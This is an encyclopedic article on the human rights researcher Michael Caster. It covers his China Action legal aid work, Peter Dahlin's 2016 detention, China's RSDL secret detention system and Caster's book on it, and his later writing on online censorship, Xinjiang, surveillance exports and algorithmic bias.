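# Michael Caster: from human rights work in China to research on digital repression

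## Caster's career and his legal aid work in China

Michael Caster is an American human rights advocate and researcher who studies how governments, above all China's, control what people can say and read online. He heads the Global China Programme at ARTICLE 19, a London-based organisation for freedom of expression. In 2009 he and a Swedish activist, Peter Dahlin, founded China Action, a small legal aid group in Beijing that helped ordinary citizens take local officials to court. It closed in 2016 after a police crackdown, and the two men then founded a successor, Safeguard Defenders, now based in Madrid. Caster also edited *The People's Republic of the Disappeared* (2017), a book of testimony about secret detention in China.

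### Education and posts

Some of the dates in Caster's career are firm, but others rest on a single weak source. He was in China for two periods between 2008 and 2014, according to the author's note to his *Autocrats Are Collaborating on Next-Generation Internet Controls* (2026). He has a master's degree in conflict studies and human rights from the University of Utrecht and another in law and diplomacy from the Fletcher School at Tufts University. Tech Policy Press' *Michael Caster* lists both without years, but the Utrecht degree almost certainly came first, since an early author page, Jamestown Foundation's *Michael Caster*, mentions only that one.

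Caster probably entered Fletcher in 2014, the year he left China. A school blog post, Tufts University's *Student contributes to understanding of minority rights in Asia*, describes him as about to start his second year, just after Minority Rights Group, a London charity, had published a chapter he wrote on East Asia. The post gives no year, but The Org's *Michael Caster*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts, dates his work for Minority Rights Group from 2015, which would put the start of his second year in 2015. He spent the summer between his two years at Fletcher, probably 2015, in Thailand and Myanmar as an intern with the International Commission of Jurists, a Geneva-based human rights organisation.

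According to The Org, again the only source for these details, Caster was later Asia Programme Officer at Civil Rights Defenders, a Swedish organisation, and joined ARTICLE 19 in January 2021. It gives no dates for the first job. Tech Policy Press confirms that he worked for both organisations in that order, but not the month he joined ARTICLE 19.

### Barefoot lawyers

China Action grew out of the *weiquan* ("rights protection") movement, a loose group of lawyers, intellectuals and other citizens who used Chinese law against official abuse. Cheung (2013), in *Going Barefoot in the Middle Kingdom*, traces the movement to the economic reforms of Deng Xiaoping, China's leader from the late 1970s. A market economy needed laws, and those laws gave people rights on paper that they began to claim. The government at first tolerated the lawsuits because they moved disputes from the streets into the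 courts. From 2003 it put stability first and came to treat rights lawyers as subversives.

The Chinese government can easily put pressure on lawyers because the Ministry of Justice runs the bar examination, issues licences and reviews them every year. A lawyer who takes on a case the authorities object to can lose the right to practise. Cheung also records that lawyers have been imprisoned, and that individual lawyers have been pressured through their firms and professional associations.

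"Barefoot lawyers" work without a licence, and many have no formal legal training. They can do so because Chinese procedure lets laypeople represent others in court if they charge no fee. Most Chinese law is also written in codes, so a determined person can learn it from books. The best-known barefoot lawyer, Chen Guangcheng, is blind and taught himself law. He served more than four years in prison after advocating for women forced into abortions and sterilisation.

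Cheung expected barefoot lawyers to be more confrontational than licensed lawyers and weaker on the law. Her interviews with eleven of them supported neither expectation, since most tried the courts first and several argued technical points of law with some skill. But eleven people are too few to represent the whole occupation, and Cheung cites an earlier study that found barefoot lawyers' services not professional enough.

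Dahlin gave the fullest account of why the group chose to work with barefoot lawyers in *Q & A with Peter Dahlin* (2017), an interview with China Change, a website on Chinese civil society. He said that European governments were paying to train Chinese judges, prosecutors and police, while organisations based largely in Hong Kong supported licensed rights lawyers. Hardly anyone supported barefoot lawyers, he said, although most victims of official abuse were too poor or lived too far from a big city to find anyone else. His claim is plausible because barefoot lawyers were banned from charging fees and so could not make a living from their clients, though as a founder he had reason to describe his own niche as neglected.

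### How China Action worked

The group's full English name was the Chinese Urgent Action Working Group. In an undated history of its origins, Safeguard Defenders names the group's founders as Dahlin, Caster and a small number of Chinese rights lawyers and other activists. According to Hong Kong Free Press' *Author Archives*, Caster was associate director. He and Dahlin kept the finances and the overall picture to themselves so that a colleague under interrogation could reveal little, and they asked diplomats and journalists who knew of the group not to discuss it publicly.

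The group's first job was to provide emergency help. When police detained an activist, it found a lawyer and, where necessary, gave the family money for housing, medical bills or a child's schooling. It favoured women and grassroots activists, who seldom had the contacts of better-known figures. In later years it also arranged mental health care for people released from detention. In a few priority cases it alerted embassies and United Nations human rights experts.

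Training took up more of its effort. Barefoot lawyers can almost never take criminal cases, so the courses dealt mainly with administrative law, the body of rules under which a citizen can sue a government office over an illegal detention, say, or a demolished house. They also covered China's 2008 regulations on the disclosure of government information. Dahlin described three tiers:

- A licensed rights lawyer and an experienced barefoot lawyer taught a week-long course to people from a single area.
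- The most suitable students then ran shorter courses of their own nearby, usually on one topic such as information requests.
- The most dedicated people from those courses received support to teach friends and fellow barefoot lawyers at village or neighbourhood level.

No group had more than ten members. Small groups kept costs and visibility down, but Dahlin considered trust just as important, because a barefoot lawyer often knew only one or two kinds of case and needed neighbours to ask about the rest.

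The third programme consisted of "legal aid stations". The first ones had an office and several staff, but soon each was just one barefoot lawyer, who received training and a small regular payment and took local cases free of charge. According to the group's own listing on Idealist, *Chinese Urgent Action Working Group*, these were often public interest suits, and the lawyers referred people elsewhere when they could not handle a case themselves.

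Safeguard Defenders says that by the time China Action closed, it had made 150 direct interventions for activists at risk, trained some 800 lawyers and barefoot lawyers at more than 100 sessions, and filed some 1,000 lawsuits. These are the organisation's own figures, and its secrecy left outsiders little to check them against. The training figures are at least consistent with Dahlin's limit of ten people per session, since they average about eight. The history does not include the number of lawsuits that succeeded.

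### Pressure and closure

Police and state security officers regularly broke up training sessions and also watched those the group held in neighbouring countries. According to Dahlin, from 2013 State Security repeatedly summoned one co-worker for long questioning and tried to recruit this person to inform on Dahlin, Caster and the lawyers they worked with. Activists whom the police had questioned reported that the two founders' names came up.

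The danger grew sharply in July 2015, when the authorities began rounding up rights lawyers nationwide. Within six months, the round-up had affected more than 300 lawyers, activists and relatives, according to a public statement by the Chinese Urgent Action Working Group (2016). Wang Quanzhang, a lawyer who had worked closely with the group until early 2014, was among those in custody. Caster later called him an old friend in The Diplomat's *Michael Caster on China's Forced Disappearances* (2018).

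On the evening of 3 January 2016, State Security officers raided Dahlin's home in Beijing, hours before he was due to fly out, and took him and his Chinese girlfriend, Pan Jinling, to a secret facility. Early reports, including his group's own statement, said he had disappeared on the way to the airport, but he later corrected this. The officers held him under "residential surveillance at a designated location" (RSDL), a power to keep suspects outside the ordinary detention system for up to six months. He described a padded cell and interrogations of five or six hours, often at night. Amnesty International's *China Releases Swedish NGO Worker* (2016) records that he saw neither a lawyer nor his family, and that the authorities at first refused the Swedish embassy access to him. Dahlin has Addison's disease, an adrenal disorder that can kill without daily medication, and he believed this limited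 what his interrogators were willing to do.

On 19 January state television broadcast a confession in which Dahlin said he had broken Chinese law and "hurt the feelings of the Chinese people". Dahlin later said his captors had written both the questions and the answers. He agreed to read them because Pan would stay in custody for as long as Dahlin did, and because he knew viewers would recognise the stock phrase as a sign of coercion. China deported him days later, on 25 January according to Amnesty International and on 26 January according to China Change, and barred him from returning for ten years, and Pan was also freed.

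The police never detained Caster. He had returned to the United States but was still involved in the group, and he became its spokesman while Dahlin was in custody. After Dahlin was deported, the founders began to shut down China Action, starting with the legal aid stations, whose lawyers State Security had by then identified.

### The authorities' case and the group's reply

The state broadcaster carried a police statement of the accusations in CCTV+'s *China-National Security/Criminal case* (2016). Caster answered several of them the next day in the South China Morning Post's *Detained Swedish NGO worker Peter Dahlin's colleague refutes accusation*, and Dahlin addressed others after his release.

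| Subject | Police statement, in CCTV+ | Reply by Caster (South China Morning Post) or Dahlin (China Change) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | The group was unregistered on the mainland and served as the operating arm of a Hong Kong company, Joint Development Institute | Dahlin: working without registration is at most a business offence and has nothing to do with national security |
| Money | Seven overseas organisations sent nearly 10 million yuan; Dahlin and his colleagues pocketed almost half through false salary receipts and other claims | Caster: the money came from open, competitive grants, from the European Union and embassies among others |
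| Purpose | To collect and fabricate stories of abuse for foreign critics, and to inflame minor disputes | Caster: to teach people the law, and to steer them away from petitioning and collective protest |
| Wang Quanzhang | He founded the Hong Kong company with Dahlin and belonged to Fengrui, a law firm accused of staging paid protests | Caster: Wang remained a director but had little involvement from 2014, and his work at Fengrui was separate |
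| Xing Qingxian | The group funded this activist, who allegedly helped the teenage son of a detained lawyer to leave China illegally | Caster: the group had paid for Xing's legal aid station in Sichuan, but that ended in early 2014 and it had no part in the escape attempt |

Neither the police nor the group disputes that the group took foreign money, lacked mainland registration and paid people to bring cases against officials. The police emphasized an alleged request from a foreign funder for at least 96 lawsuits a year. The group's own total of 1,000 in about six years implies a faster rate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such work threatens the state.

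Fabrication and embezzlement would be serious, and the South China Morning Post's report contains no answer from Caster to the claim about false receipts. But the authorities supported their charges on television, with statements by people in custody and pictures of invoices and bank cards, and they deported Dahlin without presenting any of this in court. The confession is poor evidence even on the details. Dahlin said he had refused to call Wang, Xing and a third activist, Su Changlan, criminals, and that his captors gave in, but in the broadcast he still speaks of "very serious crimes" in the cases of Xing and Su.

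Dahlin also said that his interrogators pressed him to say that the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by the United States Congress, gave the group its orders. He estimated its support at a few hundred thousand dollars over five years, which was crucial for one programme but far less than the European Union gave. He could not say why State Security acted when it did, since the group was doing nothing in 2016 that it had not done in 2013. He suspected that his case was useful publicity for a new law on foreign organisations, which took effect in January 2017.

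The accusations continued after the group shut down. ChinaFile's *People's Daily Details Cases of Foreign NGOs 'Endangering Political Security'* (2019) reported that the Communist Party's main newspaper had presented the group as a threat to "political security" in April 2019. China Daily's *'Secret police stations' actually volunteer hubs* (2023) used Dahlin's case to discredit Safeguard Defenders, which had published a report on Chinese police outposts abroad.

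### Safeguard Defenders

Sources give three different years for the start of Safeguard Defenders, each referring to a different event. The organisation says in its own history that it laid the foundations in 2016 and launched publicly in 2017. Two directories, OMCT's *Safeguard Defenders* and UIA's *Safeguard Defenders*, give only 2016. The third year, 2019, is when the Spanish legal entity was created. According to the *Resolución de 28 de octubre de 2019* (2020) in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, Dahlin set up the Fundación Safeguard Defenders before a Madrid notary on 13 June 2019 with an endowment of 30,000 euros, and the state entered it in the register of foundations on 28 October. The organisation had already published Caster's book in 2017.

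It took over China Action's mission and widened it to other parts of Asia. Its main countries are China and Vietnam, and its work consists of emergency help, legal training, grants to other groups, and research on disappearances and torture, according to OMCT, an international network against torture.

Caster's role in the organisation is less clear than Dahlin's. The Spanish filing lists Dahlin as sole founder and as president of a three-member board, and does not mention Caster. This does not contradict biographies that call him a co-founder, such as the one in Made in China Journal, because the organisation was already about three years old at the time of the filing. The Org lists him as a senior adviser, without dates. His 2026 article lists both ARTICLE 19 and Safeguard Defenders under his name, so he is still connected to Safeguard Defenders, though his post is at ARTICLE 19.

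## The People's Republic of the Disappeared and the case against secret detention

State Security officers held Dahlin in 2016 under RSDL, a power that had taken its current form three years earlier. RSDL is the subject of *The People's Republic of the Disappeared*, which Safeguard Defenders published in November 2017, and of several articles Caster wrote before and after the book. He argues that RSDL amounts to enforced disappearance, in which the state detains someone and then refuses to admit it or to say where they are. He also argues that no Chinese statute can make RSDL lawful.

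### How RSDL works

Ordinary residential surveillance is fairly mild. The suspect stays at home under restrictions while police investigate, and reformers in China have promoted it as a way to keep people out of detention centres. According to Dui Hua, an American human rights group that reviewed Caster's book, the time limit is as long as six months because the measure is meant to be lenient. A suspect held at a "designated location" is in custody, but the same six-month limit applies. Police had held people in such places before, including the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo after December 2008.

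The National People's Congress' *Second Amendment to the Criminal Procedure Law* (2012) came into force on 1 January 2013. Under Article 73 of the revised law, a case ran as follows:

1. Police suspected someone of endangering state security, terrorism or especially serious bribery, and decided that surveillance at home might impede the investigation. They could also use a designated location for anyone without a fixed home, whatever the offence.
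2. For the three listed categories, police or prosecutors at the next level up approved the decision. No court reviewed it.
3. Police chose the place. They could not use a detention centre or a special interrogation site.
4. Police had 24 hours to notify the family, unless they had no means of doing so. They did not have to give the reason or the location.
5. In state security cases, the suspect could see a lawyer only with the investigators' permission.
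6. After six months at most, police had to release the suspect or switch to another measure, such as formal arrest.

The government had first proposed a harsher clause that would have allowed outright disappearance for up to six months. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2012), a statement issued two days before the vote, records that the government withdrew it after protests at home and abroad. Caster (2019), in *Systematising Human Rights Violations*, points out that an earlier draft had required police to tell families why and where the person was being held, a safeguard that was later dropped. He also describes how police get around the six-month limit by moving the suspect to an ordinary detention centre, where they continue to refuse visits and sometimes register the person under a false name.

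### Changes since 2012

Under the *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2018), the provision is now Article 75 and no longer covers bribery. Bribery suspects probably gained little, because a separate law had given anti-corruption investigators their own form of secret custody, *liuzhi*, earlier that year. The six-month limit remains, and two days at a designated location still count as only one day of a prison sentence, although the detainees Caster writes about were in solitary confinement.

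According to Caixin's *China Tightens Rules on Controversial Detention System* (2025), prosecutors and the police ministry banned interrogations inside RSDL facilities in June 2025 and required police to let lawyers in within 48 hours, except in state security and terrorism cases.

A draft amendment would make a larger change by ending RSDL for people without a fixed home. The legislature's standing committee took it up on 2 November 2026, and public comment closed on 5 December. China Digital Times' article on the amendment, *《刑事诉讼法》修订* (2026), describes the lack of a fixed home as the most common ground for RSDL and gives an example of how police have abused it. In 2022 police in Hebei province wanted to hold Bao Qinrui, who owned property in their district, so they used the paperwork of a force in another town, where he counted as having no fixed home. He died on the thirteenth day with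 injuries that included some from electric shocks, and a court later convicted eleven officers. *禁止有罪推定* (Sun, Li and Liu, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, also quotes a scholar at a state academy who says that RSDL has been abused.

The draft amendment would do least for the people whose cases Caster took up. It keeps RSDL for state security and terrorism cases, and state security charges are the ones police most often use against human rights activists. Police could also add such a charge after detaining someone, as China Digital Times notes. They would have to notify every family, but still would not have to say where the person is held. Investigators could still refuse visits by lawyers, and a new 48-hour guarantee would apply only to detention centres, where people in RSDL are not held.

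### The book

Caster first used the title *The People's Republic of the Disappeared* for a 2016 article in The Diplomat, which opens with the activist Jiang Tianyong, who vanished before his train reached Beijing. The book of the same name has a foreword by Teng Biao, a Chinese rights lawyer living in exile, and eleven accounts by lawyers and activists, all but one in the first person. Caster's own chapters cover international law and how other countries could respond. Some contributors describe detentions in 2011, before the revised law existed, so their chapters are evidence of police practice rather than of Article 73.

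The account by Wang Yu, a Beijing lawyer, begins late on 8 July 2015. In Wang (2017), an extract in Hong Kong Free Press, she says goodbye to her son, who was leaving to study in Australia, and to her husband, who was travelling with him. Early the next morning police broke into her flat and took her to a hidden location. She was the first person detained in the nationwide round-up of lawyers that became known as "709" after the date. Police held her for about a year on suspicion of subversion, and her chapter covers the first two months, including torture. According to an introduction to another extract, Wang (2017), in *The Nightmare*, the authorities released her on bail in August 2016 but kept the family in a flat in Inner Mongolia under close surveillance until shortly before the book came out.

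Her husband, Bao Longjun, also disappeared that summer and wrote a chapter. South China Morning Post's *Abductions by Chinese authorities detailed in US-published book* reports that he had to ask permission even to swallow, and that guards reprimanded him for moving his lips while reciting poetry to himself. Another lawyer, Sui Muqing, wrote that after five or six days without sleep he felt as if he were being roasted and frozen at once, and thought he was dying.

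Dui Hua found isolation, sleep deprivation, threats against relatives, and questioning in the place of detention throughout the book. Nearly every case ended with a forced confession, but most contributors were not prosecuted afterward. Dui Hua therefore concluded that police wanted confessions mainly to use against other suspects or to discredit activists on television.

Outsiders cannot check most of what happened in those rooms. But the accounts come from two separate crackdowns and four cities, and so many people are unlikely to have invented the same details. The accounts are weaker evidence of how police treat the average person in RSDL, since nearly all the contributors were activists or rights lawyers.

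### What Caster wanted it to do

In an interview with Safeguard Defenders (2017), Caster gave several purposes for the book, starting with testimony. He quoted Wang Yu, who had often picked up her pen and put it down again, but forced herself to write before the memories faded. He also wanted the accounts to help foreign governments press China to abolish RSDL. He later told The Diplomat that he wanted more targeted measures, such as the US sanctions on a Beijing police official over the death in custody of the activist Cao Shunli.

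He also hoped to prepare people who might be detained next. Activists had told him that reading about others' experiences gave them some protection. He mentioned earlier Chinese writing of this kind, including a pamphlet by the activist Wu Gan. He said foreigners needed the information too, because in 2016 the word "residential" still misled many people.

Caster dedicated the book to Wang Quanzhang, the lawyer who had worked with China Action and who was still missing when it appeared. Wang spent six months in RSDL and then years in secret detention, waiting three and a half years for his trial. A court then sentenced him in secret for subversion of state power. His sentence ended on 5 April 2020, but he was not free until later that month. The case of Xie Yang, a lawyer who contributed to the book, shows how little protection publicity can give. According to China Change, by July 2025 he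 had spent 1,295 days in custody without trial on a new charge of inciting subversion, and a court had scheduled his trial for the end of that month.

### Reception and second edition

Denton (2017), in *The People's Republic of the Disappeared (1)*, told a mailing list for scholars of Chinese culture that the New York Times had reviewed the book and run an extract. Dui Hua called the book an important contribution and hoped that Chinese legal academics would read it, because many had previously criticised residential surveillance but defended RSDL in 2012. By 2024 some Chinese scholars wanted to abolish residential surveillance, according to Caixin's *Chinese Legal Scholars Call to Scrap Residential Surveillance Measure* (2024). No evidence links their position to the book, which was not released in mainland China, although Safeguard Defenders produced a Chinese edition.

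A second edition went on sale on 1 November, probably in 2019. Safeguard Defenders added a chapter on other forms of disappearance, including *liuzhi* and the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The edition also includes a new account by Zhai Yanmin, a former taxi driver who received a suspended sentence for subversion.

### The legal argument

Caster told The Diplomat in 2017 that international law forbids enforced disappearance in all circumstances, including war and threats to national security. He described the ban as customary law, which binds every state regardless of the treaties it has ratified. A government cannot escape such an obligation by passing a statute. He compared RSDL to slavery in the United States and apartheid in South Africa, which other countries opposed even though they were legal under domestic law.

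His 2019 article places RSDL in a longer history. In 2003 China abolished "Custody and Repatriation", a system for detaining migrants without a court decision, after a young worker named Sun Zhigang died in custody. Within a few years petitioners and activists were disappearing into "black jails", unofficial cells in hotels and guesthouses. RSDL then gave secret detention a legal basis, and *liuzhi* did the same in 2018 for the Communist Party's internal detention system. Caster sees both as attempts to make existing abuses look like the rule of law. That reading fits the sequence, but Human Rights Watch thought most of the other changes in the 2012 revision were improvements.

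China's defence of secret detention has changed along with the law. Caster spent months lobbying diplomats about black jails before the UN Human Rights Council reviewed China's record in 2009. China told the council that black jails did not exist, and repeated the denial in 2013. It cannot easily deny RSDL, which is written into Chinese law. In 2012 the government instead presented the new law as an advance for human rights and said police would use secret detention only in exceptional cases and under supervision. China's report to the UN Committee Against Torture also referred to the role of prosecutors.

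The committee was not persuaded, and in 2015 it called on China to repeal the provisions urgently. In August 2018 ten UN human rights experts wrote that the exceptions in the law made RSDL tantamount to enforced disappearance. Their letter followed a submission from Safeguard Defenders and three other groups, so it does not independently confirm the facts in individual cases. But readers can check the experts' point about the exceptions against the law.

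Supervision is the weakest part of China's defence. Caixin reported that Sun Qian, a deputy head of the national prosecution service, wrote in 2015 that RSDL had often departed from its purpose. Amnesty International's *China* (2025) reviewed the cases of 68 defendants, at least 15 of whom had been in RSDL. In 11 of the cases, lawyers alleged torture, and the courts dismissed every allegation without investigating.

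China can more easily rebut the claim that RSDL is always enforced disappearance. If police promptly tell a family where someone is and let a lawyer visit, the detention may still be unjust, but the person has not disappeared. Dui Hua accepts that some uses of RSDL must be more benign. Caster's argument is much stronger for state security cases, in which police can legally withhold the detainee's location and deny access to a lawyer.

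He was more cautious about crimes against humanity, saying that disappearances may qualify if they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. Safeguard Defenders' *China's Pincer move against regulated detentions* (2022) claims that its figures prove the crime "beyond any doubt". But a count of detentions cannot by itself establish that the state was attacking a civilian population.

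### How many people

In 2018 Caster said most estimates of the number of people held in RSDL ranged "from the hundreds to the thousands". He thought the planning behind the system mattered more than the total. This makes legal sense, since a crime against humanity need only be widespread or systematic, not both.

Safeguard Defenders later produced much higher figures. Its researchers searched the Supreme People's Court's online database for verdicts that mention RSDL, then scaled up the count to allow for verdicts that courts never uploaded. The group published its first estimate in *Rampant Repression* (2020) and updated it in 2022.

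| Published | Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2013 to 2019 | 28,000 to 29,000 | People, estimated |
| 2022 | 2013 to 2021 | 23,700 | Published verdicts |
| 2022 | 2018 to 2021 | 47,291 | People, estimated |
| 2022 | 2013 to 2017 | 36,675 | People, estimated (calculated from the organisation's totals) |

The two sets of estimates are inconsistent, because the 2022 figures imply more people in the first five years than the 2020 report gave for seven. The organisation must have greatly increased its allowance for missing cases. Its later estimates amount to about 3.5 people for every published verdict. The 23,700 verdicts are firmer evidence because they come from the courts, and they alone suggest that "hundreds" was far too low.

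Even so, the verdicts are a poor measure of political repression. They include ordinary criminal suspects but leave out people the police released without trial, as often happened to the lawyers and activists in Caster's book. About 6.5% of the verdicts from 2013 to 2019 that mentioned RSDL also disappeared from the database between February 2021 and February 2022.

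## How his writing turned to technology, 2014 to 2020

Much of Caster's published work before 2020 was about detention, but he wrote about the internet nearly four years before his book came out. He does not seem to have explained publicly why technology later became his main subject. The published summary of his July 2021 podcast interview, Orchid's *Michael Caster on Free Expression, Internet Access, & Human Rights* (2021), covers "fake news" laws and internet access in Asia but not his own career. His reasons can therefore only be inferred from his publications, mainly an article from 2014, another from 2019 and a long chapter from 2020.

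### Social media as a security threat

In February 2014 Caster published *The Securitization of Social Media in China* in China Brief. To "securitise" something is to treat an ordinary political matter as a security threat, which makes it easier to justify police action against it. Caster argued that the Communist Party was doing this to social media because people used it to complain together and to expose officials.

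Chinese authorities received more than six million petitions, which are formal complaints to government offices, between January and October 2013. By that year many petitioners were also posting their complaints on Weibo, a microblogging site, where other users commented on and shared them. Some posts attracted national attention and help from well-known rights lawyers.

Caster's main example of exposure was the "Li Gang" case. In October 2010 a young man drove into two girls near Hebei University, killing one, and drove on until a crowd stopped him. He taunted the crowd by shouting that his father was Li Gang, a local police official. Internet users then began a "human flesh search", a collective hunt for someone's personal details, and found that the family owned luxury properties worth far more than its salaries could buy. By Caster's account, the father lost his job and a court convicted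 the son.

The Party responded in August 2013, when Xi Jinping called on propaganda officials to build "a strong army" and "seize the ground of new media". A rule on online rumours followed within a month. As Caster described it, people accused of posting a rumour could go to prison for up to three years if the post had more than 5,000 views or 500 shares. This made it legally risky to reach a large audience, which petitions and exposés need to have any effect. After the rule took effect, police detained hundreds of bloggers and other internet users. One of the first was a 16-year-old in Gansu province who had questioned the official account of a local death. The authorities released him after an online outcry.

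The Party also set up its own websites for reporting corruption and filing complaints. Caster thought they were meant to draw reports and complaints away from social media, where lawyers and other citizens could see them. In 2012 the Supreme Court had also proposed barring lawyers from practice for up to a year if they blogged about a trial without the court's permission, though it had no power to suspend licences itself.

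The evidence that officials saw social media as a political threat is good, because Caster took much of it from their own speeches and articles. His reading of the new websites is more speculative. The government could also point to some real harm. Four people died in a stampede in 2011 after a false rumour about a chemical plant, and a girl in Guangdong killed herself after a flesh search wrongly identified her as a thief. Caster treated such cases mainly as a pretext. But he also cited a law professor who suspected that online anger had led a court to give a general's son a longer sentence for rape, which would have made the trial less fair.

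### From the police to companies

The Jamestown Foundation, which publishes China Brief, listed Caster's specialism as civil resistance and contentious politics, and the internet first interested him as a place where both happened. In the few years after this article, he wrote mostly about detention and other human rights questions, for The Diplomat, Hong Kong Free Press and Made in China Journal among others. He also has author pages at openDemocracy, OpenGlobalRights and Waging Nonviolence. The pages are undated, but all three call him a civil society consultant, so they were probably written before he joined ARTICLE 19.

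He wrote at least twice for the Guardian in 2019. The January article, quoted in humanrightsdefenders.blog's *China and its willingness to detain anyone anytime should generate more reaction* (2019), was about arbitrary detention and followed the arrest of two Canadians in China. The October article, The Guardian's *It's time to boycott any company doing business in Xinjiang* (2019), was about business in the north-western Chinese region where the government had interned Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim minorities on a huge scale.

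Caster argued that any Western company doing business in Xinjiang should consider its supply chain tainted by forced labour from the camps, and he called for a global blacklist of goods made in the region. In the reprint in the Taipei Times (2019), he wrote that Xinjiang grew 84% of China's cotton and that, by one estimate, nearly half of Europe's 150 largest companies had some presence there. His main example was Badger Sportswear, an American clothing company. Badger dropped a supplier in January 2019 after the Associated Press traced Badger's clothes to a factory inside a camp and many universities stopped selling them. A labour rights group found that Badger had never properly assessed the factory and had concealed its role as a supplier. Caster thought companies that left only after such exposure had acted too late.

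A serious objection is that a boycott would not change what the Chinese government does. In The Spectator, Maass quoted Stephan Wöllenstein, Volkswagen's head in China, who did not think that leaving Xinjiang "would solve the political problems". Anti-Slavery International replied to such arguments by saying that companies which stay have no influence either, because their Chinese suppliers listen to the government.

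A boycott of Uzbek cotton is the most encouraging precedent. More than 300 companies pledged not to knowingly buy the cotton until the Uzbek government ended forced labour in its cotton industry. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the campaign behind the pledge said the pressure had had considerable impact, and Uzbekistan was keen to have the boycott lifted. China has much more power to retaliate. In March 2021 Chinese consumers, encouraged by the Party, turned on brands that avoided Xinjiang cotton, as The New York Times' *Why Are China's Consumers Threatening to Boycott H&M and Other Brands?* (2021) reported. The objection is therefore strong as a prediction, but it does not answer Caster's moral claim that a company should not profit from forced labour even if its departure changes nothing.

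Other organisations soon took similar positions, though there is no sign that Caster's article prompted them. Rappler reported that 190 human rights groups formed a coalition in July 2020 to press companies to cut ties with Xinjiang, and Ecotextile News reported that Human Rights Watch later called for a boycott.

### Shutdowns and surveillance of minorities

In October 2020 Caster brought the two subjects together in two chapters of Minority Rights Group's *Minority and Indigenous Trends 2020*. The opening chapter covers the threats that technology poses to minorities and indigenous peoples, and a shorter one covers foreign companies and Chinese surveillance. His figures are mostly from 2018 to 2020.

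He began with access to the internet. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had counted 213 internet shutdowns in 2019, more than half of them in India. One in Indian-controlled Kashmir lasted nearly six months. Caster pointed out that a shutdown silences people and stops them from sending out evidence of abuse. Under international law, a restriction on expression must have a clear basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. ARTICLE 19 had found that Myanmar's shutdowns in minority areas failed this test, and Caster thought they were arguably meant to hide abuses.

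Governments do sometimes face a real problem. In Myanmar, for example, hate speech against the Rohingya minority spread widely on Facebook before and during the violence that drove most of them out of the country. The volume's recommendations allow a shutdown only where there is strong evidence of imminent mass killings and the internet is clearly helping to incite them.

Caster's main example of surveillance was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system used on some 13 million Muslims in Xinjiang. It collects details such as height, hair colour, religious practice and whether a relative has studied abroad. Human Rights Watch first reported on the platform in February 2018 and later reverse-engineered a copy of the app that officers use with it. The organisation found that the system combines data about each person and flags those it rates as possible threats, and that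 police detain some of them and send them to camps. Police checkpoints connected to the system also restrict where people can go, which Caster compared to a virtual fence.

He warned that such methods were spreading within China. According to the New York Times, police in one central Chinese city ran face scans about 500,000 times over a month in 2019 to check whether residents were Uyghurs.

### Exports and technical standards

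Chinese companies were also selling surveillance technology abroad. Caster cited the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which in 2019 counted 63 countries with AI surveillance tools from Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua, ZTE and other Chinese firms. Thirty-six of those countries had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects. Chinese state loans often helped poorer governments pay for the equipment. The count does not cover how each government used it.

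His most telling example was Zimbabwe's deal with CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company. Zimbabwe agreed to hand over the biometric data of millions of its citizens, which would help CloudWalk's software recognise darker faces. A country that bought the technology would also help improve it for the company's other customers, including the police in China. Such exports have continued since 2020. In September 2026 the Human Rights Foundation announced a report it had sponsored on a Chinese AI surveillance deal in Venezuela.

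Caster gave only one sentence to technical standards, though they later became a large part of his work. He was concerned that ZTE, Dahua and others were helping to shape facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) explains that the proposed standards would let surveillance equipment from different companies work together, which is a normal purpose for a standard. Biometric Update reported that the draft also required systems to store features such as race and skin colour. Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19 said that almost no experts in human rights or data protection attended the meetings.

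ITIF, an American technology think tank, argued in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that standards were not central to the problem. Police can abuse facial recognition without an ITU standard, as they did in Xinjiang. But if a standard requires every compatible system to record race, a government can sort people by race without asking for a special product.

### Bias in algorithms

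The chapter also covers unintended harm. Caster used "algorithmic bias" for cases in which software learns from records of unequal treatment and then repeats that treatment. His example from policing was PredPol, an American company whose software predicted where crime would occur. The software learned from several years of recent crime records, on the assumption that crime tends to recur in the same places.

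The trouble is that police find more crime where they look for it. Suppose that two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but police have always sent twice as many patrols to one of them, where most residents belong to a minority:

1. Officers record about twice as many offences in that district.
2. The software treats the records as a measure of crime and predicts more offences there.
3. Police send more patrols to the district because of the prediction.
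4. The patrols find more offences, which go into the records and seem to confirm that the software was right.

Caster called this a discriminatory feedback loop and said a study of police forces in England and Wales had found the same problem. He did not show how large the effect was at PredPol, and he noted that such companies' secrecy made their software hard to audit. The loop should be weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims report regardless of where police patrol.

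American courts were using similar software to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Caster described a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into one program, COMPAS. The program's predictions were right more than 60% of the time, but black defendants who did not reoffend were twice as likely as white ones to have been rated a higher risk. The company that made COMPAS rejected the charge of racial bias. Caster replied that the algorithm was secret, so outsiders could not check it properly.

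### Democracies and foreign companies

Caster considered China the worst case, but he did not treat surveillance as a Chinese problem. He criticised several democracies as well:

| Place | Practice | Caster's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The Gangs Matrix, a London police database of suspected gang members | About 80% of those listed were African-Caribbean, and some were as young as 12 |
| United States | Software that advised on whether to detain immigrants | Officials changed it so that it always recommended detention |
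| Canada | Surveillance of indigenous activists | Agencies labelled opponents of pipelines and dams "multi-issue extremists" |
| European Union | iBorderCtrl, a trial of automated lie detection at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia | The science was disputed, and the system might misread trauma or cultural differences |

Some of these practices had already met resistance. London police removed several hundred names from the Gangs Matrix in early 2020, and a Dutch court stopped a benefit fraud prediction system that had targeted many people from minorities. Caster praised the EU's data protection law and thought Europe was leading on regulation. Uyghurs had no comparable way to challenge the police platform in Xinjiang.

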